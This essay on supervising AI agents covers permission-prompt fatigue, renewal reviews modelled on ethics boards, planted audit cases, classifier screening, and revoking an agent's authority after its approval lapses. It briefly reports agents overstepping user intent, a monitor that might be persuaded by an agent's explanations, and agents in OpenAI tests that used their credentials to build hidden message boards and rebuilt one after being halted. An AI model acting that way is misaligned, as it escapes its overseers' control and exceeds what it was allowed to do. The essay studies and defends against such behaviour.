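Measuring attention requires cases whose right answer is known, and the surest way to get them is to plant some. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that screens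 each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic had an interest in this result. It published the figures when it made the classifier the default for many customers, and it says the change lets its models work unattended for longer. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and an engineer responsible for a live database might look harder. The post doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. According to the earlier post, an earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Accounting for these problems could shrink the gap a good deal, but probably wouldn't close it.

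Two independent experiments found that people performed better under easier conditions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers judged an agent's requests to take actions such as sending files and sharing documents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The table shows the groups that had to approve every action from a simple prompt.

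| Experiment | Bad requests per person | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 in a long series | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but people did best when bad requests were common and sessions were short. In real supervision, bad requests are usually rare and sessions are long.

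### What carries over from prompts to renewals

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier computer security research that found people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it. Anthropic's test fits that pattern. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the dangerous commands appeared, so part of the drop may reflect differences between people who had long sessions and people who had short ones.

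Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, so people who check an agent's work carefully can still be careless about its permissions. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved without close review more often than others. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the result gives little reason to expect awareness training to fix the problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners likewise described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time.

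A permission prompt interrupts other work and gets a few seconds of attention. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median for plain prompts was 16 seconds. A finance manager who renews one approval every three months, however, knows the date in advance and can set aside an afternoon for it. The fall from 17% to 5% therefore can't be used to estimate how often a yearly review fails.

Other causes do carry over, and they affected the boards of 1998 even without rapid prompts. Most renewals are harmless, so reviewers get used to finding no problems. Refusing a renewal causes trouble immediately, whereas a wrong approval may never be discovered. The paperwork often lacks the one fact that would matter. Repetition also becomes a problem again if the company has 40 agents and the manager renews all their permissions on the same day.

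Reviews of staff access rights are probably the closest parallel in an ordinary company. A few times a year, a manager receives a list of employees and the systems each can use, and confirms or removes every entry. The review is infrequent, like a renewal, but involves many similar decisions in a row, like a session of prompts. If the manager removes access that someone needs, that person complains the same morning, but usually nobody complains about unneeded access that is left in place. Both the repetition and the pattern of complaints encourage managers to confirm the whole list. A high confirmation rate would not prove that they do so, for the same reason as with prompts, but the company could test this by adding a few rights that nobody should hold and counting how many the managers remove.

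### Fewer and larger decisions

If people tire of small decisions, one remedy is to ask them for fewer, more important ones. Some coding agents ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step, and others ask once for a whole session. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that the methods in commercial use either widen what the agent may do without asking or rely on someone having correctly configured a sandbox, a sealed-off environment.

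In Yan's experiment, one version of the idea made people less safe. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. A second reviewed only ten that a model had picked out, including all seven that went beyond the request. A third group first set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

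The third group saw 40% fewer prompts than the first but blocked only 40% of excessive actions (97 of 245), compared with 60% in the first group and 54% in the second. Most people in that group had not really decided anything in advance, because 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". When asked about excessive actions, they approved 67%, compared with 40% in the first group. The reason isn't clear from Yan's data, but having written rules may have made people feel already protected.

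The result is tentative because Yan added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, and that group's difference from the second was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment also concerned rules for a single simulated day of everyday tasks, not renewals. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a larger decision gets more thought. For the invoice agent, one review of the whole grant makes sense because the mailbox, the payment limit and the clerk's checks depend on each other. Renewing ten unrelated agents with one signature would also mean fewer decisions, but it would probably make each renewal worse.

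### A report that shows what changed

People can't find a problem that the approval request leaves out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some had both problems). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

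Hossain and colleagues measured how much it helps to give reviewers better information. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. Both the tool and the recipient are allowed, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

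The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four displays. Everyone judged six unsafe and six harmless requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
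| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of the last step, which only rearranged those facts into a statement of their combined effect, is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either display. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

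The better displays roughly doubled the time per decision. That would be a serious problem for a prompt that appears 50 times a day, but not for a quarterly renewal. A renewal report should therefore show the original limits beside the agent's current state, describe the combined effect of the changes, and give the source of each fact.

Someone other than the agent's engineer should confirm the important entries. HHS expects such outside checks only for some studies, but an agent's owner can ask for them at every renewal, because much of the evidence is already in logs that the engineer didn't write. The report should also include the manager's reasons for accepting the original risks. *Managing What You Can't Measure*, an article on software for ethics boards, notes that the members who renew a study may not be those who first approved it, and that the minutes often contain little about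 the earlier reasoning.

### Expiry, and a reviewer who did not grant the original

If an approval ends unless someone argues for renewing it, the person who wants to continue has to make the effort. Without a rule like this, many people will send reviewers nothing. The French ethics committees studied in *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* did not require progress reports, and 81% of investigators sent no further information after approval.

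But American boards already had this rule in 1998, when approvals ended after a year at most unless renewed. The inspectors still found hurried reviews, since an end date forces a board to review an approval but doesn't make the review thorough.

Requiring the owner to argue for renewal might uncover more problems than requiring a form, though none of the studies above compared the two. The invoice agent's owner could be required to state what the agent is still needed for, which result would have been a reason to stop it, and what the results were. If the answers repeat the previous renewal word for word, the reviewer should ask whether anyone checked again.

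Someone with no stake in the first decision should then review the argument. A manager who approved the agent in July has some reason to hope that the decision was right, and may not notice an assumption that seemed obvious then. We lack direct evidence that a fresh reviewer finds more problems at renewal, but an undercover investigation shows how differently reviewers can judge the same papers.

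*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress, describes how GAO investigators invented a device for healing women after surgery, a company to make it and a researcher with a false medical licence. They sent a study plan to three private ethics boards. One board thought it "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously after minor edits. That board had not checked the company's claim that the FDA had cleared the device, though a search of the FDA's public database would have shown the claim was false. A member of another board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board asked for the results of animal tests mentioned in the plan, and an employee there later called the plan "junk".

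The investigators picked boards that required little paperwork, and they tested first approvals, not renewals. Three boards are also too few to show how often reviewers disagree. But sending the first board's decision to either of the others would have revealed the danger.

Two reviewers help most when they work from different information. If each independently misses half of the problems, together they miss a quarter. If both read the same summary, the second reviewer won't catch a problem the engineer left out of it. At the invoice company, an accountant from another team could read the logs and write a recommendation, and the finance manager, who owns the grant, would still make the decision.

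### Planted cases

The GAO's false device was a planted case. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* explains that the agency acted after the undercover operation against Coast IRB, which was overseeing about 300 active studies by some 3,000 investigators. In its 2023 audit, the GAO listed mock protocols among the possible ways to measure how well boards work.

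A company can use the method more often and at less risk. The clerk who reviews the invoice agent's work checks 50 payments a week. Most weeks, an internal auditor could add one false entry to the clerk's list, such as a payment to a supplier whose name is similar to the correct one. The entry would exist only on that list, so no money would move. After three months, the company would know roughly what share of errors the clerk catches.

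The share of planted errors the clerk catches also helps estimate how many errors the agent made in the payments checked. If the clerk catches three in four planted errors and finds three real ones, there were probably about four real errors. Without planted errors, a clerk who stopped paying attention would find fewer real errors, and the agent's record would look better.

Renewals are too rare for the same approach to work quickly. Suppose the auditor puts one false entry in each renewal report. A reviewer who notices only half of them would still catch two in a row 25% of the time. That reviewer would catch five in a row only about 3% of the time, so five catches would be much better evidence, but collecting them takes more than a year of quarterly reviews. A company with many agents can collect enough evidence sooner by pooling all its reviewers' results, though this measures the review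 process rather than any one reviewer.

Planted cases measure how attentive reviewers are, but none of these studies tested whether they also make reviewers more attentive. They might, because they make problems less rare. They could also teach reviewers to look only for the kinds of error the auditor likes to plant, so the auditor should vary them. The company should tell staff that it plants cases, and after a single miss it should check the report's design before blaming the reviewer.

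### Automatic screening, and whether it only moves the problem

Automatic screening has the strongest measured results of any remedy here. In Anthropic's test, the classifier caught six and a half times as many dangerous commands as people did, and its results did not get worse in long sessions. The tester caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

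People refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. People and the classifier therefore seem to miss the same commands, so a person who glances at everything adds little to a good classifier. A person who sees only a few doubtful cases might add more, but Yan's second group still approved 46% of the excessive actions, even though the model had flagged all seven for them.

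The classifier also misses real problems. In the test Anthropic described in the earlier post, it let through 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

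Screening only moves trust from one model to another, and the second model changes too. At the time of the earlier post, the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, which has successors. In 2026 Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with invented cases, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Screening models can also be inconsistent without any update. Yan had a model label 20 software tools ten times each, and its labels for what a tool does varied for 5 of the 10 difficult ones.

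So a company should treat the screen as part of what it approved. Replacing the screen changes enforcement, so the grant should name its version along with the agent's. If the supplier doesn't allow pinning, the company can run the screen every week on a fixed, varied set of forbidden requests. If the screen blocks all 300 requests in such a set, its miss rate on similar requests is probably below 1%. Software has an advantage here over a clerk, who can also change but couldn't be tested 300 times a week.

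The screen also shouldn't be the only barrier. The payments system enforces the $2,000 limit in ordinary code, so a mistake by the screening model can't raise it. The screen shouldn't read the agent's explanations of its actions either. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations from what its classifier reads, leaving only the user's messages and the actions, so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

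Screening is safest when it only decides how much attention each renewal gets. Software can compare an agent with its grant, flag any differences, and send renewals without differences to a short review. Reviewers can then examine a sample of those renewals in full to check whether the software missed anything. If the software approved renewals outright, they would become a faster version of the same formality.

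### The invoice agent's renewal report

Ethics boards have long used a standard list of what a progress report should contain. The list in Relias Media's *Continuing review* includes the number of participants, any unexpected problems, changes since the last review, new information about risks and the current consent form. Relias Media's *Points to consider during continuing review* adds questions for the reviewer, such as whether the researchers still follow the agreed procedures and whether the board should add or relax special precautions.

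The invoice agent's report for 20 October could fit on one page. The accountant who prepares it did not approve the agent and does not run it. The figures are invented. They assume the July grant kept the rule that any error in the weekly check cuts the limit to $500 until a later check is clean.

| Entry | Position on 20 October | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What the manager approved | Matching invoices and paying suppliers on file, up to $2,000 each, because a test suggested an error rate below about 1% | Grant of 20 July |
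| What is running | The approved model; instructions reworded in September after a quick review | Automatic comparison with the grant |
| Work done | 2,610 payments, against a limit of 3,000 | Payments system |
| Human checks | 490 payments, not the planned 650; down from 50 a week to 10 since 21 September | Clerk's log |
| Errors found | 3 wrong payments | Clerk and bank statement |
| Planted errors | Clerk caught 9 of 12 | Internal auditor |
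| Payment limit | Fell to $500 three times; last returned to $2,000 after a check of only 10 payments | Payments system |
| Combined effect | The agent has its full limit, but people now check one payment in 20 instead of one in four | Accountant |
| Not tested since July | Emails with hidden instructions; invoices from 14 new suppliers | Engineer, confirmed from test records |
| Case for renewal | Suppliers get their money on time, and the team has no spare clerk to take over the work | Finance team |
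| Case against | The evidence no longer shows an error rate below 1% | Accountant |
| Recommendation | Renew for three months, not six; keep the limit at $500 until a clerk completes a clean check of 50 | Accountant |

The entry on human checks is the most important, and a report about the agent alone would have omitted it. The drop in human checks set off no software trigger, and it also weakened the rule that restores the payment limit. If the agent were getting 5% of payments wrong, a sample of 50 payments would contain no errors about 8% of the time, compared with about 60% for a sample of 10.

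Three errors in 490 payments is an apparent rate of 0.6%. The clerk missed a quarter of the planted errors, so the estimate rises to about 0.8%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.2% to 2.4%. The range should be wider still, because 12 planted errors are too few to measure precisely how often the clerk misses errors. The company can no longer tell whether the agent is as good as it was in July.

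The finance manager should have to write a sentence in reply to the case against renewal before signing. In some quarters, the auditor could also put one error on the page before the manager sees it, such as the wrong model release, and correct it before the decision takes effect. If the manager signs without noticing, the company learns that the review missed an error, which it could not have learned from the approval rate.

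## What happens when an approval lapses

Suppose the finance manager takes the accountant's advice in October and renews the invoice agent's approval until 20 January. In January the accountant is away, nobody prepares a report, and the approval lapses while the agent has work in progress. Ethics boards have a strict rule for lapsed approvals, with one narrow exception.

### When a study's approval runs out

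HHS allows no grace period. If a board hasn't re-approved a study by the expiry date, approval ends automatically, even if the investigator sent the documents on time and the board reviewed them late. The researchers must then stop enrolling people, stop treating and contacting those already enrolled, and stop analysing any data that identifies them.

The exception covers people already enrolled, if continuing is in their best interests. For example, a patient may be benefiting from a trial drug or may be at greater risk without it. The investigator can make this decision at first, perhaps with the patient's own doctor, but should seek the board's confirmation as soon as possible. The board's chair can confirm the decision without waiting for a meeting, either for the whole group or for one person at a time. For Veterans Affairs research, University of Nevada, Reno's *Additional Requirements*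 requires the investigator to immediately send the chair a list of the people who might be harmed by stopping, and gives the chair two business days to decide.

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on Expiration of JHM IRB Approval* (2025) lets the board's chair allow enrolled participants to continue for a stated period if the investigator applied in time but the board hasn't finished its review. If the investigator never applied, the study closes. The board cannot extend the old approval, and restarting the study requires a completely new application.

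A lapse doesn't mean anyone has found a fault. HHS doesn't count it as a suspension or termination, and a board doesn't have to report it as one, although a pattern of lapses may be reportable misconduct. Suspension and termination are deliberate decisions. A board might suspend a study while it investigates a serious allegation, and it must promptly give its reasons to the investigator, the institution, the funding agency and HHS.

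A board that withdraws approval still has to protect the people in the study. It may need to decide whether they should stay on the treatment for a while, transfer to another hospital in the same study, or move to ordinary care. If they stay on the treatment, HHS wants researchers to keep collecting their data, especially safety data.

Who should finish an agent's remaining tasks also depends on why its approval ended. If the approval reached its expiry date and nobody has found a fault, it may be reasonable to let the agent finish a few urgent tasks. But if the company revoked the approval because the agent paid a fraudster, a person should finish them. In both cases, the logging and the clerk's checks should continue until the last task is complete.

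### How often work carried on anyway

Work can continue after an approval lapses, even when a rule says it must stop. Tsan, Grabenbauer and Nguyen (2016), in *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews*, examined audits from 74 to 75 Veterans Affairs sites. These committees oversee animal research, much as ethics boards oversee research on people.

| Year | Protocols audited | Approvals that lapsed | Lapses in which work continued |
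|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,347 | 75 (5.6%) | Not recorded |
| 2012 | 1,286 | 53 (4.1%) | 25 (47.2%) |
| 2013 | 1,147 | 23 (2.0%) | 6 (26.1%) |
| 2014 | 1,067 | 46 (4.3%) | 12 (26.1%) |
| 2015 | 982 | 27 (2.7%) | 2 (7.4%) |

In 2012, researchers continued their research during almost half of the lapses. By 2015 they did so in only 2 of 27 lapses, though with so few cases the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

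In a typical year, about 80% of sites reported no lapses, while about 14% had lapse rates above 10%. Four sites exceeded 10% in at least three of the five years. Neither the size of a site's research programme nor the type of committee it used made a statistically significant difference to its lapse rate.

Each year, every site received its own figures beside the national and regional averages, and Tsan and colleagues suggest that this feedback "might be in part responsible" for the improvement. The evidence is weak, because there was no comparison group and the study wasn't designed to find causes. But feedback takes little effort, so a company with many agents could reasonably send each team its own lapse rate and the number of times its agents acted after a lapse.

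### Four ways to handle a lapsed agent

A company can take away some of an agent's powers and leave others, so it has more choices than a research team. It should write into the grant at the start which powers the agent will keep when the grant lapses. Otherwise, the agent will lose permission to do even the lesser work.

| Response | Main cost | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop completely | Work piles up or people have to do it | A delay would harm nobody, or the agent itself is under suspicion |
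| Return to the previous version | That version's known faults come back | A change to the agent caused the lapse, and the previous version's approval would still be in force |
| Only read or draft | People have to carry out every action | The doubt concerns the agent's actions and not its access to information |
| Finish urgent work only | An agent without a current approval keeps acting | Interruption would harm someone, and no person can do the work in time |

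Stopping the agent is the sensible default because it requires the least judgement, but the work this creates is easy to underestimate. The invoice agent makes about 40 payments per working day, so if a clerk needs ten minutes for each, replacing it takes nearly seven hours a day. A company where nobody can do the agent's work by hand will be reluctant to let any approval lapse, so it is worth keeping a clerk in practice.

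Returning to the previous version doesn't help when an approval's expiry date has passed, because the earlier version's approval has usually expired too. When a change caused the lapse, the company has to restore the old harness and memory along with the old model, because the old model with the new memory would be an agent nobody has tested.

The earlier model may also be unavailable. The supplier retired the invoice agent's first model on 31 July, so the company can't go back to it in January. If a supplier redirects requests for retired models, trying to go back could start an untested model without warning. A company that can't tolerate an interruption could approve a second model in advance and keep testing it, which would roughly double the testing. Otherwise it has to choose one of the other three responses.

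An agent limited to reading or drafting is still of some value. Shajari's trading agent, for example, can still analyse the market after it loses permission to place orders. After an agent changes, a firm could keep only the permissions for which the evidence still applies.

The ability to read data is also a power, which is why HHS stops researchers from analysing identifiable data after a lapse. If the invoice agent lost its approval because confidential text had appeared in a payment reference, restricting it to reading and drafting would still let it read the same confidential mail. Limiting the agent to drafts also protects the company only if someone reads them.

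Finishing urgent work is sometimes safer than stopping. If an agent stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database, customers may be locked out. In that case, the company should let it finish or reverse the move but start nothing else. As in research, the exception should protect the people who depend on the work, and inconvenience to the agent's owner isn't a good enough reason to use it.

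### Actions that outlive the grant

All four responses assume that the company can control what the agent does next. But by the time a grant lapses, the agent may have queued payments, given part of the job to a sub-agent, or passed a copy of its token to another program. Cancelling the agent's run may not affect any of these. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, and in every one an action could still take effect after the framework had reported a run as cancelled. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that every action has to pass through.

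*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident that shows the same problem on a larger scale. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests used credentials they legitimately held to turn a shared software repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Halting the experiments had evidently not removed the access that made the board possible.

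Airlock, the system that Zhan and colleagues propose, gives each sub-agent a lease, which is a time limit, and no more permissions than its parent has. A program on each computer ends any task that outlasts its lease. If a company set every lease to end no later than the grant, the sub-agents' tasks would end by the time the grant lapsed, without anyone having to find the sub-agents. The agents also never hold the credentials for outside devices, so they cannot copy them.

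Stopping everything would be simpler, but it can also block unrelated work, as Zhan and colleagues found in a smart-home test. A faulty schedule reached an assistant that controlled a lamp, while an unrelated agent ran two other devices. If nobody intervened after the alarm, the assistant sent an average of 13 wrong lamp commands per run. Blocking every device prevented these but also blocked all 10 of the unrelated agent's commands. A system called Airlock traced which work had used the faulty schedule and stopped only that work, which prevented the wrong lamp commands and let through all 10 of the other agent's commands. The test involved bad data, not a lapsed approval, but a company ending one of several grants also has to choose between stopping everything and stopping only the work that relied on that grant.

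Stop commands also take time to arrive. In the main tests, the slowest 1% of those sent to the busiest computer took about 2.3 seconds or longer. The check therefore has to happen at the point where an action takes effect, so that a payment can't go through because a stop command arrived late.

### Checking the version before each action

Shajari's design does this with a version counter. If a firm approves a trade under version 41 and new evidence lowers the agent's limit while the trade is still queued, the counter advances to 42. A program then compares the two numbers and refuses the trade. If the firm's rules allow another attempt, the trade has to go through the whole approval again under version 42.

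Nobody edited a policy or withdrew a permission in this example, so a system that reacted only to those events would have let the order through. A lapse should advance the counter as those events do, because it leaves the agent with no authority.

The counter covers all of the agent's authority and advances whenever any part of it changes. A change to one power therefore makes every waiting order out of date, including orders that don't use that power. Each time the invoice agent's payment limit moved between $500 and $2,000, software would have to recheck the whole queue, which it can do quickly.

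Some changes affect a single order but not the agent's general authority. If someone withdrew the compliance clearance for an $8,000 order, the agent's $10,000 limit and the version number would stay the same. Shajari proposes a second counter for such cases but hasn't built it.

An order could also pass the check just before the limit falls and reach the broker just after. A firm can close this gap within its own systems by making the check and the action a single step that no other change can interrupt. With an outside broker, checking just before sending only narrows the gap, unless the broker also refuses out-of-date orders.

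Shajari's test sent the out-of-date order directly to the checking program, which rejected it. The test therefore didn't cover the queue.

### Confirming that nothing is left running

A counter protects only one gate, but Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, address the harder case in which an agent's work has spread across several companies' systems. They point out that cancellation is only a request in MCP and A2A, two protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other. Revoking a token may not stop the work either, because another service may already have accepted a job that no longer needs the token.

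The procedure first retires the grant in a permanent record, after which nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each system where the agent could have an effect then installs a fence, a check that refuses any later action relying on the retired grant. Finally, every system lists the work it still holds or accepted before its fence, and the procedure matches each message sent between systems with a record of what happened to it. Without this matching, two systems could both correctly report no remaining work while a payment instruction was still in transit between them.

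Suppose the invoice agent and a purchasing agent use the same sub-agent to read scanned documents. Shutting down the sub-agent when the invoice agent's approval lapses would also stop the purchasing agent's legitimate work. In Zhu and Wang's scheme, a task may continue only if another current grant is enough by itself and the system explicitly moves the task to that grant, so a task that needed both grants has to stop.

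The procedure ends in one of three verdicts: the old grant can cause no further action, something is still active, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. Waiting, however long, never changes the second or third verdict to the first.

Zhu and Wang prove that if the first verdict appears, every action accepted under the old grant before a fence is accounted for, and no fenced system will accept another action under that grant. The proof needs nine assumptions. The most demanding are that the company has a complete list of the systems the agent could reach, that every action passes through a gate on that list, and that every transfer between systems has its own identifier. Proving that the procedure will finish requires two more assumptions, mainly that every system eventually responds. The procedure can't undo actions that a system accepted before its fence.

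They also show that if one service can neither list its outstanding work nor refuse old requests, no method can always give a correct, definite answer. The honest verdict in that case is that the evidence is insufficient.

The tests compared what happened to an action that the agent had already scheduled.

| What the controller did | Late actions that took effect |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received an acknowledgement | 2 of 2 |
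| Retired the grant, with no fence | 1 of 1 |
| Retired the grant and installed a fence | 0 of 2 |

The fence also worked after a restart and against a program using outdated information. All 17 test cases ended as the design predicted, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had falsified to test it. These results support the claim that the fence is decisive. But the tests ran on a local system with simulated actions and no outside services, so they can't show how many real suppliers could provide the evidence the procedure needs.

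The invoice company can put a fence in its own payments system, just before payments go to the bank, since it almost certainly can't install one at the bank itself. It can then treat any payment the bank has already accepted as paid.

### 140 payments in the queue

The invoice agent's approval lapses at 9 a.m. on 20 January. It has 140 payments in the queue, worth at most $280,000, and 12 of them are due that day. The payments system compares the grant's version with the current one before it releases each payment, so it blocks all 140. The agent's mailbox access and its sub-agents' leases end too, and new invoices stay in the mailbox.

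The other 128 payments can wait for the review. It is best to have a clerk handle the 12, so that nobody has to rely on an agent without a current approval. The clerk would need about two hours to check each invoice against its order and pay it by hand.

Suppose the clerk has only one hour and can pay six of the twelve invoices. The finance team sends the manager a list of the other six and how a delay would affect each supplier. Four are large firms that can wait until tomorrow. Two are sole traders who need the money to pay wages. The manager can let the agent make those two payments under a written permission that names each supplier, invoice and amount and ends at 5 p.m. The clerk then checks both payments against the bank statement. A decision within two business days, as at Reno, would come too late, so the grant should name a deputy who can decide when the manager is away.

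When the manager renews the approval, someone has to remove the payments already made by hand before the queue restarts. Otherwise, the agent may make them again. The remaining payments then go through a check under the new grant. If the grant sets a $500 limit, any larger payments go to the clerk.

### Who may extend an approval, and for how long

The permission for the two sole traders covers only named payments, but a manager will sometimes want to keep the whole agent running until the review is finished. A research board can't allow this, and a company should do so only if the review began before the approval expired and stopping would harm people outside the company. If nobody had started the review, as in January, the agent should wait for a new approval, much as Johns Hopkins Medicine requires a new application.

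The grant's owner or the named deputy should make the decision. The engineer and the team that relies on the agent can explain the need, but they have too much stake in the outcome to decide. Five working days is a reasonable maximum, since a review that is already under way should take less. During that time, the payment limit should fall to $500, which cuts the most the agent could pay out in a week from $400,000 to $100,000.

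A second extension should need the approval of someone more senior, and a third should not be allowed. The person who grants an extension only has to decide whether the work is urgent, and paying suppliers nearly always is. Nobody asks whether the error rate has risen or whether the clerk still checks 50 payments a week. With 13 one-week extensions, a three-month approval would last six months without anyone having examined the agent and decided that six months was safe. A change that only a review would find would then go unnoticed for an average of 13 weeks instead of six and a half.

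The company can also remove the incentive to finish a review late by keeping the next review on its original date. After a lapse, HHS lets a board re-approve a study for less than a year to keep its original anniversary date. Likewise, if the manager finishes the January review on 3 February, the next one can stay on 20 April. HHS also recommends recording why each lapse occurred. If both of the invoice agent's recorded lapses happened while the accountant was away, the company needs a second person who can prepare the report.
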